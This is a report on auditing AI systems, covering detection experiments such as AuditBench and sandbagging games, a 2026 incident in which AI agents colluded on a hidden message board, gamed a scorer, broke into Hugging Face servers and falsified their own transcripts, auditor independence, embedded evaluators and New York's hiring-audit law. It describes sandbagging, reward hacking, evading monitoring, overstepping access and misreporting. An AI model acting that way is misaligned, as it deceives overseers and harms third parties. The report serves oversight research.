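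How the researchers planted a fault also mattered a great deal. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had received the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model whose faults arose by accident, so a tool that works on one kind of planted fault may fail on a real one.

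Ordinary chat was enough to expose behaviours that show up in most conversations. It also exposed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts across the four models that had it. It rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. But when the agent had that model write the user's side of conversations, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to identify the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the versions with weaker training against confession.

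The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might do better. On the other hand, the agent knew that every model had a planted fault, and it could guess ten times. An auditor of a real product doesn't know whether it has a fault and may report one that isn't there.

### Hidden abilities and false accusations

The experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, included sound models. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities, for example by doing badly on a test of hacking skill. This could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

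One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing worse than they could on some tests unless the input contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read test transcripts, question the models and examine their internals, but could not train them. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, and they called one of the two real sandbaggers "the only model that should be deployed".

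The odd habits made sound models look suspicious, and the sandbagger's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes. A method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internals correctly flagged one sandbagger. It also gave false warnings because of the odd habits, and the auditors did not trust it enough to rely on it.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed before and cleared one of the sound models, but became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model. They scored two out of five, which is still worse than random guessing.

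Training was more useful than this score suggests. Training on one correct example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on the test where the second one was underperforming. Some sound models also improved, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer who wants to know what a model can do needs only the improved result. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone can prove it was there.

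The experiment had only one team of auditors, so it cannot establish a general detection rate. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to catch, because their developers trained them to deceive auditors. That makes the experiment a fair test of auditing a dishonest developer, but a severe test of auditing an honest one whose model has learned unwanted behaviour by accident.

False accusations become a bigger problem when an auditor checks thousands of models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested AI agents that look for customers who have fine-tuned a company's model for harmful purposes. The agents could read the customer's training data and question the fine-tuned model. They caught 50% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

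Suppose a company handles 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are harmful. The agents would catch 50 of the harmful jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 21 would be correct. The company could use the alerts to decide which jobs its staff should review, but it could not fairly ban customers on that evidence alone.

### Whether deeper access helps

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor who sees only outputs can show that a fault exists by producing an example, but can offer little evidence that none exists. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Thousands of test conversations might show no sign of this and still leave doubt. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether anything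 in the model's internals distinguishes the two groups. If nothing did, the chatbot could hardly be treating them differently.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box tests have the advantage of being usable on any model, however it works inside. But it leaves open when auditors need more than this minimum.

Later results support Casper and colleagues most clearly on training. They listed fine-tuning among the advantages of white-box access, and in the sandbagging experiment it was the only method that reliably brought out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see data and documents from outside the model, which the success of Anthropic's agents with training data supports.

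The evidence for examining models' internals is weaker. In *AuditBench*, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. The three best methods did not require access to the internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not include fine-tuning or gradient-guided attacks among their white-box tools, so their results do not refute Casper and colleagues. Their best methods also need more than a public chat window, because the auditor has to control how the conversation begins or who is speaking. For a closed model, this would often require the developer's cooperation. If an auditor could negotiate only a few kinds of access, permission to train the model and search its training data would probably be more useful than seeing its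 internals without time to interpret them.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods become less reliable if a model behaves differently during an audit. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that frontier models can recognise some evaluations and change their behaviour in response. METR has published MALT, a dataset of behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations, including sandbagging and getting a high score without doing the task properly.

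A company can also make a model look better under audit than it is in use. This might be deliberate, or it might happen by accident when training meant to remove a dangerous ability only makes the model reluctant to display it.

More tests cannot solve this problem, because even a million clean results would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test, and the 95% limit would apply only to that behaviour. Records of real use are better evidence because nobody produced them for the auditor. If the model is more careful in tests than in those records, the difference is an important finding even if the auditor doesn't know the cause.

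In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that current models might not yet be able to avoid basic monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face seven months later showed that agents could interfere with the records investigators rely on, although those agents were trying to raise their scores rather than hide their abilities.

### The Hugging Face attack and its investigators

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

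The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, but OpenAI ran no such check.

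Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 took part. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked rather than answers to their tasks.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped after the original two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually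 received.

The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, the whole set contained about two billion words, and reading it would have taken each investigator more than 20 years of eight-hour days. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

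These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deceptive message without making clear that it was deceptive. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. METR noticed no case of the analysis agents lying but could not rule it out.

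The investigators could still check some conclusions independently. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one, and estimated from this that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they thought they had records of only a little over 90% of that activity. They also established which models took part, the order of the main events, and that many agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

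At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done, because agents had learned to run one command while the transcript showed another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification might have left no trace. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. These limits excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including causes in training, could take weeks or months.

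The investigators learned a lot from internal records in six days, but they knew what had happened and roughly where to look. An audit before the attack would have been harder. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so an auditor with access to training records might have found a warning sign two months earlier. An auditor who tested only the public models would have had almost no chance of finding one.

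### Which faults audits find

The experiments and the Hugging Face case suggest that an audit's reliability depends on the kind of fault as well as the auditor's access.

| Kind of fault | Access needed | How reliably auditors find it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors, or a large gap between groups | Black-box, with labelled test data | Reliably, if each group is large enough |
| A habit that appears in most conversations | Black-box | Usually |
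| Behaviour with a rare trigger | Unusual kinds of prompting, training data or internals | Unreliably, even when auditors know there is a fault |
| A hidden ability | Permission to train the model | Training can bring out the ability, but proving concealment is hard |
| Staff ignoring a required procedure | Records and interviews | Reliably, if the records are complete and genuine |
| Skilled deception by the company | The highest assurance level | Not yet |

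For the hiring model, most of the important faults are probably in the first two rows and the fifth. For example, a clean audit with enough test cases and good records would be fairly strong evidence that the model does not reject women at a much higher rate than men. The same kind of audit would provide little evidence about whether a frontier model hides a dangerous ability, because the auditor would need to train the model to find out.

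The last row matters most for companies with a strong reason to cheat. Until auditors can work at the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, readers of a clean report have to assume that the company was broadly honest with its auditors.

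## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they examine

An auditor may play down a serious fault, and the company being audited can encourage this in four ways. A vendor of hiring software, for example, can choose an auditor known for mild reports. It can pay the auditor, who will then hope for next year's contract. It can limit access, perhaps by handing over test data only for the jobs where its model does well. It can also control publication by insisting on approving the report before anyone else reads it.

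An auditor can be free of one kind of influence from a company and still be subject to others. An auditor who refuses the company's money still needs its data, and an auditor sent by a regulator may have signed a contract that forbids publication.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must have a private firm audit their emissions every year, and they used to choose and pay the firm themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 plants and worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement at those plants for two years.

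At those plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, which covered the cost of a proper audit, as market fees often did not. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept their existing audit arrangements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

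Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so incompetence cannot explain the false readings. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, the separate effect of each change is unknown.

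Random assignment and central payment of auditors could work in much the same way for AI companies if a law made audits compulsory, but in a voluntary scheme a company could turn away any auditor it disliked. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second team could rerun a bias audit of the hiring model and expect a similar impact ratio, but it could not easily check a finding that a frontier model has no hidden abilities, because the second team might miss them too. Gujarat also had a regulator who could punish the plants, which probably explains why the worst polluters responded most, whereas many AI evaluators report only to the company and the public.

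### Rating agencies and accounting firms

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to grade the bundles. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government certified the agencies, but this did not help much. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only years later, and these were never large enough to threaten its survival.

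Financial audit has a better record, although the audited company still pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's clients left. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required a committee of the company's board, instead of its managers, to choose the auditor. It also created the oversight board that Brundage and colleagues would like to copy for AI.

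Scholl is less impressed by these safeguards. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. AI auditing would have this problem from the start. If a government licensed three organisations to audit frontier developers and one did poor work, revoking its licence could remove a third of the country's auditing capacity.

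### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market with more government control than the one for credit ratings. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, set outcomes such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack specialist knowledge and change their rules slowly, while competing private regulators could hire experts and develop better methods. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated this way.

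Fathom's independent verification organisations resemble private regulators. According to Scholl, however, developers would volunteer for verification in exchange for some protection from liability, and the verifiers would lack a private regulator's power to impose substantial penalties. A verifier could refuse certification, but would then lose a paying client. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that verifiers working to government standards could keep factual questions separate from political ones. Scholl doubts this, because the facts about vaccine safety have not kept vaccines out of politics.

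Scholl mainly objects that verifiers will compete on speed and price while doing only what the government's rules require. Building buyers want strict fire codes because they would suffer in a fire, but some AI buyers may prefer light checks because much of the harm could fall on other people.

Whether he is right depends largely on how often regulators catch lenient verifiers. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $50 million in future profits, and a lenient verdict would keep a client worth $2 million. Leniency then pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above 4%. If the government learns of bad verdicts only after a catastrophe, the chance is probably much lower. If it rechecks one audit in five and catches half of the lenient verdicts it rechecks, the chance is 10%, and an honest verdict has the higher expected profit.

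Licensing therefore has a reasonable chance of working where a second team can repeat the test, as with the hiring model. Scholl's objection is stronger for hidden abilities and other faults that a recheck could easily miss.

He also argues that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. Random assignment would end competition for clients, but a regulator could make verifiers compete on accuracy by giving more work to those whose findings are confirmed when someone rechecks them.

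### Pooled fees, assignment, cooling-off periods and public inspectors

Under a pooled fee, every developer pays into a common fund that pays the auditors. An auditor's income then depends less on pleasing one company. But if companies can still choose their auditors, a strict auditor may get no work, so pooled fees are much more useful when someone else chooses.

A regulator could choose the auditor, as California's experts suggested the state consider. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new bundles of loans, but the final law only ordered a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea. For AI, the regulator would have to match auditors to subjects, because a specialist in biological weapons may know little about computer security. It could draw at random from a list of qualified teams, although some subjects might have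 only two.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest created by jobs rather than fees. AB 1405 has one for people who move from a company to its auditor. US banking law restricts the opposite move: for a year after leaving government, some senior examiners cannot take a job with a bank they examined. Like an examiner who hopes to join a bank, an AI evaluator who hopes to join a frontier developer has a reason to be lenient. Long bans would discourage some specialists from becoming auditors, so a year seems a sensible compromise.

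Public inspectors would have a legal right to see records, which changing how auditors are paid or assigned would not provide. The nearest model is the resident bank examiner, to which Anthropic compared its own programme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates the programme's independence, because a bank cannot choose its government examiners or set the terms of their access. However, bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so a public inspector might discover more than METR but tell the public less.

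### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Both companies promised such access in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the scheme that Anthropic announced on 15 October, which has three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
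- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. So far only METR has it, for six of its staff.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

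| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR has laptops, office space and systems much like those of the company's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task; no internal Slack messages |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to staff on an approved list |
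| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Publication | No veto in the second and third tiers; approval needed in the first | Assessors publish after redaction; Apollo faces extra limits on what staff tell it |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none; terms for the others unclear |

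The extra limits on Apollo could matter a great deal. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer said that a manager ignored a warning, no document recorded it, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

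METR is more independent than most auditors because it refuses payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that companies do provide access and free tokens (usage credits for their models). The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth $400,000, but METR could have paid for them with less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. It cannot buy access to a company's internal models, so it has more reason to worry about losing that access than about losing the credits.

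### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. Its five conditions are a useful standard for both programmes, although many signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from stronger rights.

Independence requires that an auditor have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to meeting these requirements, although redactions limit METR's control over the published text. SecureBio's does not, because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic announced a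 commercial partnership in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement on other business.

Among OpenAI's evaluators, Goodfire is the one whose independence is in doubt. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to assess a possible buyer impartially.

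OpenAI does better on the second condition, which calls for several organisations with different expertise. It has four such organisations, while Anthropic has given its deepest access only to METR.

The third condition is transparency. Companies should let evaluators publish their findings and evidence, with redactions made only through a time-limited process and only to protect a few critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board. Both companies let evaluators disclose that redactions have affected their conclusions. But intellectual property is a broad category in a company whose main asset is knowing how to train models, so a redaction could meet this condition and still remove most of the evidence.

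The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Donations give METR some protection against losing funding, but a smaller evaluator that depends on one developer's goodwill has much less.

The fifth condition is that evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close, but it excludes model architecture, which those exceptions do not cover. OpenAI's programme falls well short. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted OpenAI's narrower terms. Evaluators evidently have limited bargaining power while companies can choose whom to invite.

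### What the critics say and how the companies reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. She thought only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees, who help outsiders see what they have missed. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who contacts it and is not on the approved list, so an employee with an embarrassing story would probably not pursue it.

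OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and could obtain official statements about what they learned informally. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's investigation will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Those commitments are weaker than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

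Both companies bargained hard over the publication terms. According to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though talks with Anthropic had changed by 8 October. The companies feared that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

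Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

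Earlier cases show that companies can influence a report without changing its main conclusions. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), relaying Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public information, though the researchers maintained that the main conclusions had not changed. Changes in emphasis can still matter because many readers read only the first page.

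Evaluators have nevertheless published unfavourable findings about the companies they examine. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote of the section on automated research: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing.

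METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the first major report under Anthropic's new terms, and it shows their limits. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. California's proposal to give regulators unredacted findings would at least let someone outside both organisations check that judgement.

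A small team may not be able to make full use of employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He still prefers the programme to having none, and calls it a pilot, which seems fair because METR can choose what to read but cannot read everything.

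### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. In the posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual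 property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three sent a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies saying they feared the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter disclosed, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

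The public evidence is not enough to show which account is right. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, which is evidence against a complete break. However, METR got less than it had asked for.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees know that one colleague says he lost his job over his conversations with METR, but they don't know which rule he allegedly broke. A cautious employee might well say as little as possible to an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, without discussing the three cases.

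The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions call for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but protect only the evaluators from retaliation. California's SB-53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Embedded evaluators fall into neither group, so legislators who want evaluators to hear from employees would need to extend the protection to those conversations.

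## Whether audits and internal controls change what organisations do

Even if a skilled, independent auditor reports that a hiring model rejects too many women, the employer can keep using it. Kim and colleagues write that audits are meant to hold organisations accountable for their AI systems, but that this outcome is "rarely realized". New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it is the best-studied test of whether making audits mandatory improves accountability.

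### Who decides whether Local Law 144 applies

The law took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios every year, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

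The law sets no minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that employers only have to report their ratios. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under federal discrimination law. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then buy fairer ones.

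New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. When the city proposed the rules, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that they were narrower than the law, which covers tools that "substantially assist" human judgement. Most commercial tools sort candidates before a person makes the final decision. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says a company can properly treat itself as exempt if managers play the predominant role.

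Suppose two employers use the same hiring model and give its score a weight of 40%. The first gives 30% each to an interview and a written test, so the score has the most weight and the law applies. The second gives 60% to the interview, so the law does not apply. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion".

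### What 391 employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

The researchers could not tell from these numbers whether any employer that had posted nothing had broken the law. Such an employer might not use a tool of this kind, might have decided that its tool was exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, might notify candidates by email, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be nine in ten if only 20 of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, but fewer than one in ten if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered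 the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One employer had clearly changed its conduct to comply, choosing not to use these tools for jobs in New York City although it used them elsewhere. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair its recruiters were, and no law requires employers to publish bias audits of human recruiters.

The published results were very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. One would expect to see this if employers were hiding bad results, though the researchers could not prove that they were.

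Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. An employer that thought it had a 2% chance of paying that much would face an expected fine of about $11,000. Posting a bad result could give a plaintiff evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case, so the employer's lawyer might well advise against it.

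*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 by early November 2024. The law evidently created business for auditors, but the increase does not show that hiring became fairer, and some of the later audits may be annual repeats.

### Enforcement since 2023

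The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement, which it called "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied mainly on complaints, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency. Better call routing would have a limited effect, because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

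The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

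The agency has since become much more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the aggressive approach of the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026 he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the agency reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the agency can use against harmful algorithms, but it only restates that law's requirements and cites no penalty. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

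New York's experience is therefore mostly evidence about a disclosure rule with little enforcement. Illinois, by contrast, has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and requires notice rather than audits, according to National Law Review. Connecticut will require notice from October 2027 and lets evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination cases. That could give employers a reason to test their tools, whereas in New York a bad test result mainly creates legal risk.

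### Companies named in an audit

Unlike employers under Local Law 144, who publish their own results, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the Gender Shades audit as outsiders. They named three companies whose software often misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested those three and added two companies.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
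|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results. This is good evidence that the audit affected what engineers worked on.

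The comparison with the unnamed companies is weaker. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so their error rates might also have been falling. If Amazon's rate had been 50% at the time of the first audit, it would have improved slightly more than IBM's did. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random. They used the same photographs in both audits, so a company could have tuned its software to that kind of image. The results do not show whether customers used the more accurate software fairly.

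Workplace safety provides stronger evidence about publicity. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. But these employers knew that OSHA could inspect and fine them too. A bad audit of an AI company might have less effect on its competitors if no regulator could act on it.

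### Who can stop a release

Bad publicity usually comes after release, so someone inside the company has to be able to delay a product before then. Company documents are often vague about who that is. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier safety frameworks and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Many companies said just that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

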